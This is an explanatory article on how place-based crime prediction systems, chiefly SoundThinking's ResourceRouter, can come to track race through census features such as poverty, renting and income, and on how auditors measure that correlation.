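# Poverty, renting and income as proxies for race in place-based crime prediction

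## How place-based crime prediction works and what a proxy for race is

Place-based crime prediction uses software to score small areas of a city for the risk of crime in a coming period, usually so that police can decide where to patrol. It builds on hot spots policing, the older practice of concentrating patrols on the few places where much of a city's crime happens. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), an overview from a US think tank, the idea spread in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on forecasting crime from data. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, funded seven agencies to develop models. Programs that score people instead of places are a separate category and raise different problems.

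Some place-based systems predict crime from crime records alone. Others add facts about the neighbourhood, such as the distance to a bus stop or census figures on income and housing. Each input to a model is called a feature. In American cities, poverty, renting and income vary with a neighbourhood's racial make-up, so a model that never receives a race variable can still produce scores that correlate with race. A feature that has this effect is called a proxy for race. Whether a particular feature acts as a proxy depends on how the model turns features into scores.

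### From recorded crime to a patrol

The example here is ResourceRouter, a patrol system from the Californian company SoundThinking. In *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) published ResourceRouter's feature lists and code from an experiment on removing features that correlate with race. Two of the five authors work for SoundThinking, which explains their access and is a reason to read their conclusions with some care.

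SoundThinking's ResourceRouter divides each city into grid cells of 250 by 250 metres, and each day into police shifts. Each row of data covers one cell during one shift. A city of 100 square kilometres has 1,600 cells, so three shifts a day produce about 1.75 million rows a year. A row is labelled 1 if a crime of the relevant type was recorded in that cell during that shift, and 0 if not. Nearly all the labels are 0. Each type of crime, such as burglary, robbery or car theft, has its own model, according to SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Frequently Asked Questions*.

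The labels count reports rather than crimes. Einarsson and colleagues use calls for service (requests for police) and concede that trust in the police affects who calls. Label bias is a systematic gap between the crime that happened and the recorded crime a model trains on. SoundThinking tries to limit it by modelling only crimes for which the gap should be small. Its published modelling policy (SoundThinking, 2023) excludes drug offences, prostitution and most other minor crimes from ResourceRouter. Officers tend to find those crimes by being present, so a model trained on them would send officers back to where they had already been looking.

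The model uses about 150 features. Many are counts of past crime in the cell, in neighbouring cells or on the same shift, over windows running from the last 3 days to the last 364. Others measure the distance to banks, churches, bus stops or motorways, or record the weekday, holidays, weather, slope of the ground and moonlight. The features also include the cell's row and column on the map, with a comment that the model should not use them very much unless other geographic factors are missing. A small share of the features are census figures.

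The model is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree sorts rows by a chain of yes-or-no tests and gives each resulting group a score. *CAS*, Willems's 2014 slides on a Dutch police system, gives a simplified example of such a chain for burglary in Amsterdam. In an average square of 125 by 125 metres, the chance of a burglary in the next two weeks was 1.4%. If the square had had a burglary in the last three months, the chance was 4.7%. If the ten nearest known burglars also lived less than 400 metres away on average, it was 6.1%. If, in addition, there had been a burglary in the last four weeks, it was 7.2%.

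One tree is crude. Boosting builds many in sequence, each of which corrects some of the error that the earlier ones leave, and adds up their scores:

$$F(x) = F_0 + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F(x)}}$$

Here $x$ stands for the features of one row, $f_k(x)$ for the score from tree number $k$, and $F_0$ for a starting value. The number $\eta$ keeps each tree's contribution small; Einarsson and colleagues set it to 0.1 and allowed at most five tests in a chain. ("Gradient" is the slope of the error, which determines what the next tree should correct.) The second formula turns the total into a number $p$ between 0 and 1. Because crimes are so rare, the code gives rows with a crime extra weight in training, so $p$ is well above the real chance of a crime and is used to rank cells.

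A model with hundreds of trees is too large to read directly, so auditors need a summary of which features matter. The usual summary is gain, which is a feature's share of the total reduction in the model's error. Each test in a tree splits a group of rows in two and reduces the error. The gain of median rent is the sum of the reductions from tests on median rent, divided by the sum from all tests on all features. If tests on rent account for 12 of 200 units of error reduction, the gain is 0.06. Gain has no sign, so a value of 0.06 could mean that high rent raises a cell's score, lowers it, or raises it downtown and lowers it in the suburbs.

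To measure accuracy, Einarsson and colleagues held back the last six months of data and computed the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random row with a crime above a random row without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.9 means the model orders nine out of ten such pairs correctly.

AUC measures how well a model ranks all the cells, but police never patrol most of them, and two models with the same AUC can put different cells at the top. Willems checked the top of the ranking separately for Amsterdam. Over two weeks in early 2014, the highest-scoring 3% of the area contained 45 of 218 burglaries, or 20.6%, about seven times what a random 3% would be expected to contain.

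The last step is to turn the scores into patrols. On an undated product page, SoundThinking describes software that picks a specified number of patrol areas for each shift, giving more weight to violent crime, and shows them to officers on a colour-coded map. A 15-minute timer runs while an officer is in an area, and the software then blocks that area for a set time so that patrols move on. For residents, the ranking of the cells is what matters, because a feature changes where officers go when it moves a cell above or below the cut-off.

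### Where the census figures come from

American crime models take their neighbourhood figures mostly from the American Community Survey (ACS), a continuous sample survey in which the US Census Bureau asks households about income, rent, race and other topics. One year's sample includes too few households in small areas, so the Bureau pools five years of data. It publishes many of the results by block group, an area that usually has 600 to 3,000 residents, and by tract, which contains one or more block groups. A block-group figure comes from few households and can be fairly inaccurate. The *2020 Block Group PDB Documentation*, the Census Bureau's guide to a database of such figures, has an appendix on margins of error.

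Einarsson and colleagues used the five-year figures for 2021. They describe the areas as tracts, but their published script downloads block groups. Anyone repeating the work would need to check which they used, because the size of the area can change how strongly two measures appear to be correlated.

Block groups do not line up with grid cells, so the script cuts every cell into 16 smaller squares, gives each square the value of the block group beneath it, and averages the 16 values. All the cells that lie wholly inside one block group therefore get the same median income, including one that is mostly car park.

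Auditors also need to check feature names against the census tables behind them. The script labels one feature as the percentage of the population below the poverty level, but calculates it by dividing the number of poor families by the total number of people, which gives a figure far lower than the official poverty rate. Its "households with no income" are households with less than $10,000 a year. Neither choice necessarily makes a model worse, but an auditor who compares the official poverty rate with race would be testing a different variable from the one in the model.

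The same script produces the race measures, which are four census shares: Black alone, Hispanic, white alone, and all non-white. The authors use these shares only to compare them with each feature, and the code removes them before training.

### Which systems use them

PredPol, for years the best-known American product, used no census data. It predicted crime from the type, place and time of past crimes. Much like seismologists' models of aftershocks, it assumed that each burglary raises the expected rate of burglary nearby and that this effect fades. Reporters still found in 2021 that its predictions fell disproportionately on Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The company, by then called Geolitica, ceased operations at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking absorbed its engineers, patents and customers.

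ResourceRouter, which grew out of an earlier product called HunchLab, uses census features. Einarsson and colleagues list 19 in their experiment and mark 10 of them as part of the production system.

| Subject | In the production system | Added for the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Median household income; share of households with no income | Density of households with no income |
| Poverty | None | Share and density of people below the poverty level |
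| Renting | Share of homes rented; median rent | Density of rented homes |
| Vacancy | Share of homes vacant | Density of vacant homes |
| Work and schooling | None | Share and density of unemployed people and of people without a high-school education |
| People and housing | Median age; mean household size; density of population, homes and vehicles | None |

The researchers added the extra features to give their removal procedure more to work on. The procedure most often removed poverty, renting and income. One of these three was added for the experiment, and the other two came from the product that police departments buy. The stated purposes of the income and renting features are to measure "collective efficacy", the criminologists' term for neighbours' ability to keep order together, and "target desirability", roughly how much there is to steal.

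SoundThinking's public statements suggest that ResourceRouter doesn't use demographic data. On its product page, the company contrasts ResourceRouter with older systems that rely on "biased arrest data and demographic information". In its FAQ, it says it excludes "people data" and gives examples of additional inputs, such as the season, the weather, upcoming events and the locations of liquor outlets, without mentioning the census. The claim about "people data" is defensible if the phrase means data about identifiable people, since the median income of a block group doesn't describe any one person. The contrast with demographic information is much harder to reconcile with a production list that includes median age and household size. Both web pages are undated, and the company may have changed the features since the list appeared in January 2024. A police department can find out which features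 are in use by asking for the current list for its own city.

The Dutch police initially used neighbourhood data in their Crime Anticipation System (CAS) but later stopped. In 2014 Willems, who developed the system, included demographic and socioeconomic figures from the national statistics office among its inputs, along with crime history, the number of bars and banks, and the distance to known offenders. A 2018 conference paper, *The Politics and Biases of the "Crime Anticipation System" of the Dutch Police*, lists the data sources as the central crime database, the municipal population register and the statistics office.

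Accounts conflict on whether CAS used ethnicity. VICE (2020) listed the number of "non-Western immigrants" among the variables the system had used, along with one-parent households and benefit recipients. But in DutchNews' *Dutch police to use data mining to predict burglary and muggings* (2017), Willems said that ethnicity was not included because it was a "politically incorrect variable". Most likely, some version of the system counted immigrants and the 2017 version did not, though it is unclear when the police made the change. The 2017 system still used the number of residents on benefits, which is closely related to the poverty rate, so dropping the ethnic variable would not by itself have stopped the scores from correlating with ethnic origin.

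The last version used far fewer inputs. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, under *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the police describe a model with two kinds of input, both from their own records: the number of incidents of a crime type in or around a square over 12 weeks, and the number of known suspects of that crime living nearby. Suspects become known through earlier police work, so the second count could correlate with ethnic origin if past enforcement did. After an evaluation, the police decided to phase out CAS from 1 December 2025, and the register now lists it as out of use.

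That leaves ResourceRouter as the only one of these systems in use in 2026. SoundThinking (2025) announced that the product's customer base had more than doubled in 2024 and quoted police chiefs who use it in South Bend and East Chicago, Indiana. SoundThinking's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed in August, still lists it among the company's products.

### What makes a feature a proxy

The word "proxy" has several meanings in this field. Sometimes it is just a stand-in measurement, as when Einarsson and colleagues call calls for service a proxy for crimes committed. When they discuss features, they borrow a stricter definition that Helena Kraemer and colleagues set out for psychiatric research in 2001. There, a proxy is something that goes along with a strong risk factor and seems to predict the outcome too, but has no connection to the outcome except through that risk factor. Grey hair goes with heart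 disease because both go with age. Among people of the same age, hair colour would tell a doctor nothing more. If $A$ is the real risk factor, $B$ the proxy and $O$ the outcome, then

$$P(O \mid A, B) = P(O \mid A)$$

which is to say that once $A$ is known, $B$ adds no information. Einarsson and colleagues suggest that household income may be a proxy in this sense, with social mobility perhaps the true driver of crime.

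In the context of discrimination, a proxy for race is a feature that correlates with race and through which a model's predictions depend on race. For example, two cells with identical crime histories might both score −2.0 before income is included. The trees that test median income add 0.3 to the lower-income cell's score and subtract 0.1 from the higher-income cell's, giving −1.7 and −2.1. If the cut-off for a patrol is −1.8, only the lower-income cell gets one. If that cell's residents are mostly Black and the other's are mostly white, and this pattern holds across the city, the patrol map depends on race through income, even though the model has no race variable.

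To act as a proxy for race, a feature must both track race and influence the scores. A feature that no tree tests cannot affect the scores, however closely it tracks race. In the experiment, the hour of the shift and the weather could not track race, because they are the same for every cell in the city at a given moment.

A feature can be a proxy for race in the discrimination sense without being one in the epidemiological sense. Suppose that low-income neighbourhoods in one city really have more burglary, whatever the race of their residents. Income is then not a proxy in Kraemer's epidemiological sense, because it predicts burglary in its own right. But if those neighbourhoods are mostly Black, income is still a proxy for race in the discrimination sense, because it makes the scores rise with the Black share of residents. Einarsson and colleagues argue that a race-correlated feature need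 not be discriminatory if the difference in crime is real. Their argument is about whether a model may use the feature, and it can be right even though the feature is a proxy.

Suppose that in another city burglary is equally common everywhere, but the police record more of it in Black neighbourhoods. A model there can use income to recover the racial pattern in the records. Income predicts recorded burglary only because it tracks race, so it is a proxy in both senses. The correlation between income and race could be the same in both cities, and so could the gain from using income.

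## Why poverty, renting and income follow race across neighbourhoods

In both of those imaginary cities, as in most real American ones, income, poverty and renting are correlated with race. This is because households of different races differ on average in income and home ownership, and tend to live in different parts of a city. If every block group had the same racial mix, the household differences would hardly matter to a place-based model, because no census variable could help identify which areas were Black.

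### The gaps between households

Median US household income was $87,460 in 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). The official poverty rate was 10.2%, the lowest on record. Both figures differ widely between groups.

| Group | Poverty rate, 2024 | Median household income, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 18.4% | $59,980 |
| Hispanic | 15.0% | $73,260 |
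| White | 7.6% (non-Hispanic only) | $91,930 |
| Asian | 7.5% | $126,300 |

The poverty rates come from the UC Davis Center for Poverty and Inequality Research's *How do race and Hispanic origin relate to poverty?*, and the incomes come from Contreras (2026), *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground*. In 2025 the Hispanic poverty rate fell to 13.9%. No other group's rate changed by a statistically significant amount, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026), so the 2024 figures are still a fair guide.

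The white income figure probably includes Hispanic people who report their race as white. According to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *The Racial Gap in Median Income in the United States Is Expanding*, the median for non-Hispanic white households alone was already $92,530 in 2024, and the Black median was 60.5% of it. Dividing the 2025 figures in the table gives 65%, but most of that increase comes from the change of definition. Black incomes rose faster than white ones, by 4.8% against 3%, which would lift the ratio only to about 62%. An auditor can also mix the two definitions in a race measure, because "white alone" in a census table includes Hispanic people unless the table is limited to non-Hispanic people.

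Homeownership varies just as much by race. In the third quarter of 2026, 65.5% of all households owned their home, according to the Census Bureau's *Housing Vacancies and Homeownership*. FRED's *Homeownership Rates by Race and Ethnicity* (2025) reports a rate of 74.4% for non-Hispanic white households at the end of 2024. The rate is roughly 45% for Black households and just under half for Hispanic households. So about a quarter of white households rent, compared with more than half of Black households.

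Models use older figures than these. The newest neighbourhood data are the five-year ACS figures for 2020 to 2024, which put the national median income at $80,734 (Census Bureau, *Median Household Income Increased for Most Race and Hispanic Origin Groups*, 2026). The 2021 to 2025 figures are due in January 2027 (Census Bureau, 2026). A model that scores cells in December 2026 therefore relies partly on interviews from early 2020, and a neighbourhood can change a good deal in that time.

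### How household gaps become neighbourhood gaps

Income explains only part of why Black and white Americans live apart. From 1934 the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages, which let families buy with small deposits and long repayment terms, but it mostly refused to insure loans in or near Black neighbourhoods. Another federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, graded city districts for lending risk and coloured the lowest grade red on its maps, which gave redlining its name. Historians disagree about how much harm the maps themselves did, since many of the red districts were already poor and lenders already avoided them. In many of the remaining districts, deed clauses called restrictive covenants barred sale or rental to Black people and often to other groups. The Supreme Court made the covenants unenforceable in 1948, and Congress outlawed housing discrimination in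 1968.

By then a generation of white families had bought homes that later rose in value. Many of them could help their children with a deposit, but Black families with the same earnings were less often able to. This is one reason renting can follow race even among households with equal incomes.

Eviction adds to the gap because it can push a family into a cheaper district and keep it from saving for a house. Evictions cluster in low-income Black neighbourhoods, according to research collected by Mapping Pretrial Injustice, an advocacy project critical of the risk scores that courts use before trial. One study in the collection found that Hispanic tenants in mostly white neighbourhoods were twice as likely to face eviction as those in non-white ones. Crowell (2026), in *Harvard State of the Nation's Housing Report*, lists discrimination among the problems that Black households still face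 and describes a federal retreat from fair-housing enforcement.

Among children who grow up in the poorest neighbourhoods, Black children are more likely than white children to remain in such neighbourhoods as adults. *Race, Crime, and Police Interaction* (MacDonald, 2021), a review of the research with new analysis of arrests, cites a finding by the sociologist Patrick Sharkey. Of children who grew up in the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods, 55% of Black children still lived in the poorest tenth as adults, compared with 19% of white children.

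The usual measure of separation is the index of dissimilarity:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|\frac{b_i}{B} - \frac{w_i}{W}\right|$$

Here $b_i$ and $w_i$ are the numbers of Black and white residents in tract $i$, and $B$ and $W$ are the totals for the whole metropolitan area. The index is 0 if every tract has the same mix and 1 if no tract has both groups. It equals the share of either group that would have to move to another tract for every tract to have the same mix.

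The sociologists John Logan and Brian Stults used the 2020 census to calculate an average Black-white index of about 0.55 for American metropolitan areas, down from nearly 0.8 in 1970. The average Hispanic-white index was in the mid-0.40s and had hardly changed in decades. The Black-white index is still above 0.7 in Chicago, Milwaukee and Detroit, but below 0.5 in Phoenix and Las Vegas.

Simple arithmetic shows how separation turns a household gap into a neighbourhood gap. Suppose a city has only Black and white residents, and each group has its national poverty rate wherever it lives. If $s$ is the Black share of an area, the area's poverty rate is

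$$\text{poverty} = 7.6 + 10.8\,s$$

because 10.8 points is the difference between 18.4% and 7.6%. An area that is 90% Black then has a poverty rate of 17.3%, and one that is 10% Black has 8.7%. In a mixed city where Black shares run only from 20% to 40%, the rates run from 9.8% to 11.9%, a difference smaller than the sampling error in many block-group figures.

Real gaps between neighbourhoods are often much wider than this, because poor Black families tend to live near other poor families, whereas the formula assumes they are spread evenly across Black areas. According to MacDonald, Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to live in a high-poverty neighbourhood surrounded by other poor neighbourhoods.

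### What each variable measures and where it fails

The official poverty rate is the share of people whose family's cash income before tax is below a threshold, which depends on the family's size and its members' ages. In 2025 the threshold was about $32,970 for a family of four and $16,330 for a person living without relatives. Going by national rates, poverty separates Black and Hispanic areas from white and Asian ones but hardly separates white areas from Asian ones, because white and Asian people have nearly the same poverty rate.

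Student districts are the best-known exception. The Census Bureau leaves students in dormitories out of its poverty calculation but includes those in rented houses nearby. It compares each unrelated housemate's income separately with the $16,330 threshold, and that income may not fully include money from parents. A mostly white district next to a university can therefore have a poverty rate as high as that of the city's poorest Black neighbourhoods.

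The official measure also ignores tax credits, food aid and housing subsidies, and it uses the same thresholds in cheap and expensive places. The Census Bureau's Supplemental Poverty Measure accounts for these. In 2024, Black poverty was more than three points higher than Hispanic poverty under the official measure, but the two were almost equal under the supplemental one, at 20.7% and 20.3%, according to the Institute for Research on Poverty's *Who Experiences Poverty?*. The ACS uses the official definition, so a model's poverty variable may identify Hispanic neighbourhoods less reliably than the hardship there would suggest.

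The rental rate is the share of occupied homes that have tenants, so it counts households rather than people. Hembre (2026), in *New homeownership measure puts people first*, reports that just over half of American adults own their home, well below the household rate of about 65%. For example, a couple who own their home and live with three grown children count as one owning household, although the children do not own the home.

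Nationally, the gap between white households and Black or Hispanic ones is wider for renting than for poverty. Black households are nearly 30 percentage points more likely to rent than white ones. But renting also varies a great deal for reasons unrelated to race. Young people tend to rent, blocks of flats hold mostly renters, and expensive cities have more renters of every race. According to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Residential Vacancies and Homeownership, Second Quarter 2026* (2026), 69.0% of households in the Midwest owned their home, compared with 60.5% in the West. A downtown of new towers full of young white professionals can have a higher renter share than any Black neighbourhood in the city. Student districts are an exception for both renting and poverty, so a large university can weaken the correlation of both with race across a city.

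Like crime researchers, some jurisdictions treat renting as a sign of risk when they score individual defendants before trial. Mapping Pretrial Injustice found housing questions in the tools of about two thirds of the jurisdictions it studied. One tool assigns up to 13 points for questions about owning, renting and contributing to rent, compared with 10 for a past prison sentence. A patrol model instead applies an area's renter share to everyone who lives there, including homeowners.

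Median household income is the income of the middle household when an area's households are ranked by income. It differs among all four groups in the table, including white and Asian households, which have similar poverty rates. If an auditor measures race as the share of all non-white residents, a prosperous Asian suburb and a poor Black neighbourhood both count as non-white, and they pull the correlation with income in opposite directions. The auditor could then judge income harmless in a city where it closely follows the Black share of residents.

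Black middle-class suburbs are the clearest exception. Prince George's County in Maryland, outside Washington, has a Black majority and a median household income well above the national median. A model that uses income would tend to treat such a place like a white suburb with similar earnings. White retirement districts are exceptions in the opposite direction, with low incomes but few renters. Median income also doesn't reflect household size or how widely incomes vary. A block group where everyone earns about $70,000 can have the same median as one that is half public housing and half expensive flats, though their poverty rates would differ widely.

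### How much the correlation varies between cities

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two variables follow a straight line; 0 means no linear relationship. Criminologists usually combine poverty, unemployment, public assistance and similar measures into one index of "concentrated disadvantage", so their main figures rarely show how each measure correlates with race.

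In a 1997 study of 343 Chicago neighbourhoods, Robert Sampson, Stephen Raudenbush and Felton Earls used factor analysis to build an index of disadvantage. Factor analysis groups variables that rise and fall together and gives each one a loading, which is roughly its correlation with the group. On the disadvantage factor, poverty had a loading of 0.93 and the Black share of residents had a loading of 0.60. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 0.56 for the correlation between poverty and the Black share. Homeownership belonged mainly to a different factor, along with how long residents had lived in the same house, and the Latino share belonged to a third, along with the share of people born abroad. In Chicago in 1990, poverty was therefore a fairly good guide to where Black residents lived, and renting was probably a worse one.

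Other cities need not resemble Chicago, even if households in them have the same racial gaps. Take the formula for poverty again, and suppose that everything besides race moves an area's poverty rate up or down by a typical 6 points (the standard deviation). The correlation between poverty and the Black share is then

$$r = \frac{10.8\,\sigma_s}{\sqrt{(10.8\,\sigma_s)^2 + 6^2}}$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the Black share across areas. In a city where half the areas are 90% Black and half are 10% Black, $\sigma_s$ is 0.4 and the correlation is 0.58. Where half are 40% Black and half are 20%, $\sigma_s$ is 0.1 and the correlation drops to 0.18. Student districts and downtown towers add to the 6 points and lower it further, while clustering of poor Black families raises it. The size of the areas and the choice of statistic also change the result. An audit from Chicago therefore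 cannot stand in for one from Phoenix.

Race can also be closely correlated with recorded crime. MacDonald describes a study of 355 block groups in St. Louis in which the correlation between gun violence and the Black share of the population was 0.69. In a city like that, almost any variable that follows the Black share will help predict gun violence, whether or not it contributes to the violence.

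### Why researchers struggle to separate race from disadvantage

Criminologists ran into this problem long before crime-prediction software existed. By the late 1980s, studies of American homicide disagreed about whether poverty, inequality or the Black share of the population mattered, and estimates for the same variable differed in size and even in sign. In *Structural Covariates of Homicide Rates*, Kenneth Land, Patricia McCall and Lawrence Cohen (1990) traced much of the disagreement to collinearity, meaning the explanatory variables were too closely correlated to separate their effects reliably. Across cities, metropolitan areas and states over several decades, they found that median income, poverty, income inequality, the Black share and the share of children not living with both parents moved together so closely that they combined them into a single measure of "resource deprivation".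 Higher deprivation on this measure was consistently associated with higher homicide rates across places and decades.

That made the results stable, but because the index includes the Black share, researchers cannot use it to answer the original question of whether homicide follows poverty or race.

Standard regression theory shows how collinearity does its damage. Suppose a researcher estimates the effect of poverty on crime while holding the Black share constant. The uncertainty of the estimate grows with the correlation $r$ between the two by a factor of

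$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.5 between poverty and race multiplies the standard error by 1.15, which is hardly noticeable. At 0.7 the factor is 1.4, and the researcher needs about twice as many areas to get the same precision. At 0.9 it is 2.3, which requires more than five times as many. The researcher can separate the effects of poverty and race only by using areas that break the usual pattern, such as poor white areas and prosperous Black ones, and these become rarer as the correlation rises.

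More data can separate poverty from race only if some neighbourhoods depart from the usual pattern, and large American cities often have no poor white neighbourhoods to compare with poor Black ones. MacDonald cites Robert Sampson and William Julius Wilson's 1995 observation that few large cities had even one poor, mostly white neighbourhood comparable to the poorest mostly Black ones. Ruth Peterson and Lauren Krivo's *Divergent Social Worlds* (2010), which used national data on thousands of census tracts in 91 large cities, reported that very few white neighbourhoods were as disadvantaged as typical Black ones. The gap also appears at the level of whole cities. MacDonald compared 221 large cities using data from 2014 to 2018 and found that, even in those with the most disadvantaged white populations, Black residents had higher unemployment and more poverty on average.

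In a hypothetical city, the white tracts have poverty rates from 5% to 20%, and each extra percentage point of poverty goes with 0.4 more recorded burglaries per 1,000 residents. Tracts with 10% poverty have 10 burglaries per 1,000, so if the same line continued, a tract with 35% poverty would have 20. All the tracts that poor are Black, and they have 30. The extra 10 might be label bias from heavier policing of Black areas, or the effect of poverty might become much steeper above 20%, whatever the residents' race. Both explanations fit the data, and only data from poor white tracts could show which is right. The city has no such tracts, so any separate effect of race estimated by a statistical program depends on the assumption that the line stays straight.

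Columbus, Ohio, was one of the few places where researchers could come close to comparing equally poor Black and white neighbourhoods, because it had some extremely poor white ones. Krivo and Peterson found in 1996 that extreme disadvantage went with more crime in both white and Black areas there, which counts against the idea that race by itself explains the difference in crime. The comparison was still imperfect because, as MacDonald describes their results, the Black neighbourhoods with the most violent crime were clustered together, unlike the poorest white ones. A Black and a white tract can have the same poverty rate but very different surroundings, which matters because many patrol models count crimes in neighbouring cells.

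Police behaviour can also create differences between neighbourhoods that seem to come from the neighbourhoods themselves. MacDonald notes that New York officers stopped more people in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, even after researchers took poverty and crime into account. After the police carried out reforms under a court settlement, the link between stops and the share of Black residents disappeared. In MacDonald's own analysis of block groups in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, Black and Hispanic arrest rates were higher in more disadvantaged areas, but white arrest rates were not. A model trained on arrests could therefore learn to associate poverty with more crime largely from the arrests of Black and Hispanic residents.

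The National Academies' *Proactive Policing* (2018), a review by an expert committee, distinguishes racial disparity from racial bias. A disparity is a difference in outcomes, such as higher arrest rates for Black people, and it may arise partly because Black people experience more poverty. Bias is behaviour that depends on a person's race. Neighbourhood correlations establish disparities, but where there are no poor white areas, they cannot show how much of a disparity comes from poverty and how much from bias.

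Collinearity harms prediction much less than it harms estimates of each variable's separate effect. A boosted-tree model can forecast recorded burglary well from poverty, renting or other variables correlated with them, even if nobody knows why those variables are correlated with burglary. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model has captured the effect of poverty rather than that of race.

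## Measuring how closely a variable tracks race

An auditor who can't separate the effects of poverty and race can still measure how closely one tracks the other in a given city. The result is usually a single number, such as a correlation of 0.6. It depends on how the auditor measures race, which areas the figures describe, what form the feature takes and which statistic is used to compare the two. Changing any of these choices can move a feature across a cut-off, even if no residents have moved.

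### The race measure

Census tables give Black, Hispanic, white and non-white shares for every area. Einarsson and colleagues suggest choosing among them by the city's population and history, so the Hispanic share might matter most in the Southwest and the Black share in the Southeast. Many cities have large Black and Hispanic populations, and a feature can track one share but not the other. Across their crime models, they counted how often each feature's correlation with each share passed 0.5. The poverty share passed it eight times with the Black share and twice with the Hispanic share. Median household income passed it six times with the Hispanic share and never with the Black share, so an audit that used only the Black share would have missed income. The counts mix cities and crime types, so they don't show which pattern is typical.

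When race is measured by the non-white share, prosperous Asian areas can completely hide the correlation between low income and poor Black areas. Suppose a city has four areas of equal population. One is 60% Black with a median income of $40,000, and another is 60% Asian with a median income of $120,000. Each of the other two is 10% Black and 10% Asian, with a median income of $80,000. All other residents are white. Income then has a correlation of −0.90 with the Black share and exactly 0 with the non-white share.

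The white share gives the same correlation as the non-white share with the opposite sign, so an auditor needs to test only one. The two shares should add up to 100%, which is a useful check on the data. In the ResourceRouter script they don't, because it counts multiracial residents twice by adding their total to the two subtotals that make it up. The ACS table of Hispanic origin by race is a better source for most cities because it separates Hispanic residents from non-Hispanic Black and non-Hispanic white residents, so nobody falls into two groups.

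### The areas

Most audits start with Pearson's correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the race share in area $i$, $y_i$ is the feature, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their averages across areas. The same formula gives different results for different kinds of area. In the invented city below, eight block groups of equal population lie on either side of a railway, and each column is a tract made up of two block groups.

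| | Tract 1 | Tract 2 | Tract 3 | Tract 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North of the railway | 10% Black, 22% poor | 30% Black, 26% poor | 50% Black, 32% poor | 70% Black, 38% poor |
| South of the railway | 20% Black, 2% poor | 40% Black, 8% poor | 60% Black, 12% poor | 80% Black, 18% poor |
| Whole tract | 15% Black, 12% poor | 35% Black, 17% poor | 55% Black, 22% poor | 75% Black, 28% poor |

The correlation between poverty and the Black share is 0.32 across the eight block groups and 1.00 across the four tracts. With a cutoff of 0.5, the auditor would flag poverty in the tract data but not in the block-group data.

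Poverty in this city rises with the Black share on both sides of the railway, and it is about 20 points higher in the north, perhaps because students live there. Each tract combines a northern and a southern block group, so averaging removes the north-south difference and leaves only the rise with the Black share. If the Census Bureau had instead kept each tract on one side of the railway, joining the first two and the last two block groups on each side, the correlation would be 0.25.

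Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. UCGIS's *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, a geography reference entry, distinguishes scale effects, where small areas nest inside larger ones, from zoning effects, where the number of areas stays the same but the boundaries move. The change from 0.32 to 1.00 is a scale effect, and the change from 1.00 to 0.25 is a zoning effect.

The sociologist W. S. Robinson showed how large the scale effect can be in real data in his 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. Using the 1930 census, Robinson measured the correlation between being Black and being illiterate. It was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the nine census divisions. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy changed sign, from 0.118 across individuals to −0.526 across states and −0.619 across divisions.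 Immigrants were somewhat less likely to be able to read, but they tended to live in parts of the country where literacy was high.

Robinson's explanation was a formula that links the correlation across areas, $r_e$, to the correlation across people, $r$:

$$r_e = \frac{r - r_w\sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}}{\eta_X\,\eta_Y}$$

The term $r_w$ is the average correlation between people inside the same area. The values $\eta_X$ and $\eta_Y$ run from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the variation in each variable lies between areas rather than within them. When small areas merge into large ones, each area becomes more mixed and both $\eta$ values fall. The formula then divides by a smaller number, which raises $r_e$. $r_w$ also rises, which lowers $r_e$, but Robinson found that this effect was usually weaker.

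Poverty also correlates with race more strongly across areas than across individual residents. In the earlier example of a city where half the areas are 90% Black and half are 10% Black, the correlation across areas was 0.58. Across that city's residents, the correlation between being Black and being poor is only about 0.16.

Robinson warned against using figures for areas to draw conclusions about people. That mistake is less of a risk when auditing a patrol model, because the model receives figures for areas and scores areas. But the audit has to use the same areas as the model. If the model uses block-group figures, a correlation across tracts describes a different variable from the one the model received.

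When a model spreads block-group figures over grid cells, every cell counts equally, so a block group's weight depends on its land area. Suppose that, in the railway city, the block groups with 2% and 38% poverty cover 20 cells each and the other six cover 4 each. The correlation across all 64 cells is 0.74, while the earlier calculation gave 0.32 for the same residents. Wong (2004) gives a real example of the effect of weighting in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*. Washington, D.C., was 69% non-white, but the non-white share averaged 72% across its tracts and 56% across its zip codes.

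An auditor can handle this by calculating the correlation at least twice, once across cells to describe the pattern available to the model, and once across block groups, weighted by population, to describe the city's residents. Repeating the second calculation with tracts gives an idea of how much the result depends on the areas used. *S-maup* (2018) offers a statistical test of how sensitive a variable is to the choice of areas. If a feature is above the threshold at some area sizes and below it at others, the audit should report all the values, because a reader who saw only one could not tell that the result changes with area size.

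### Percentage, density or median

A poverty feature can be a rate, which is the percentage of residents who are poor, or a density, which is the number of poor people per square kilometre. An area with 2,000 residents per square kilometre and a 30% poverty rate has a poverty density of 600. An area with 10,000 residents per square kilometre and a 10% poverty rate has a higher poverty density, 1,000, despite its lower rate.

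A density feature can track race just because one group lives in closely built districts. In the count by Einarsson and colleagues, the density of rented homes passed 0.5 four times, always against the Hispanic share. The densities of population and of all homes each did the same. Rental density was most likely measuring mainly how closely people lived together.

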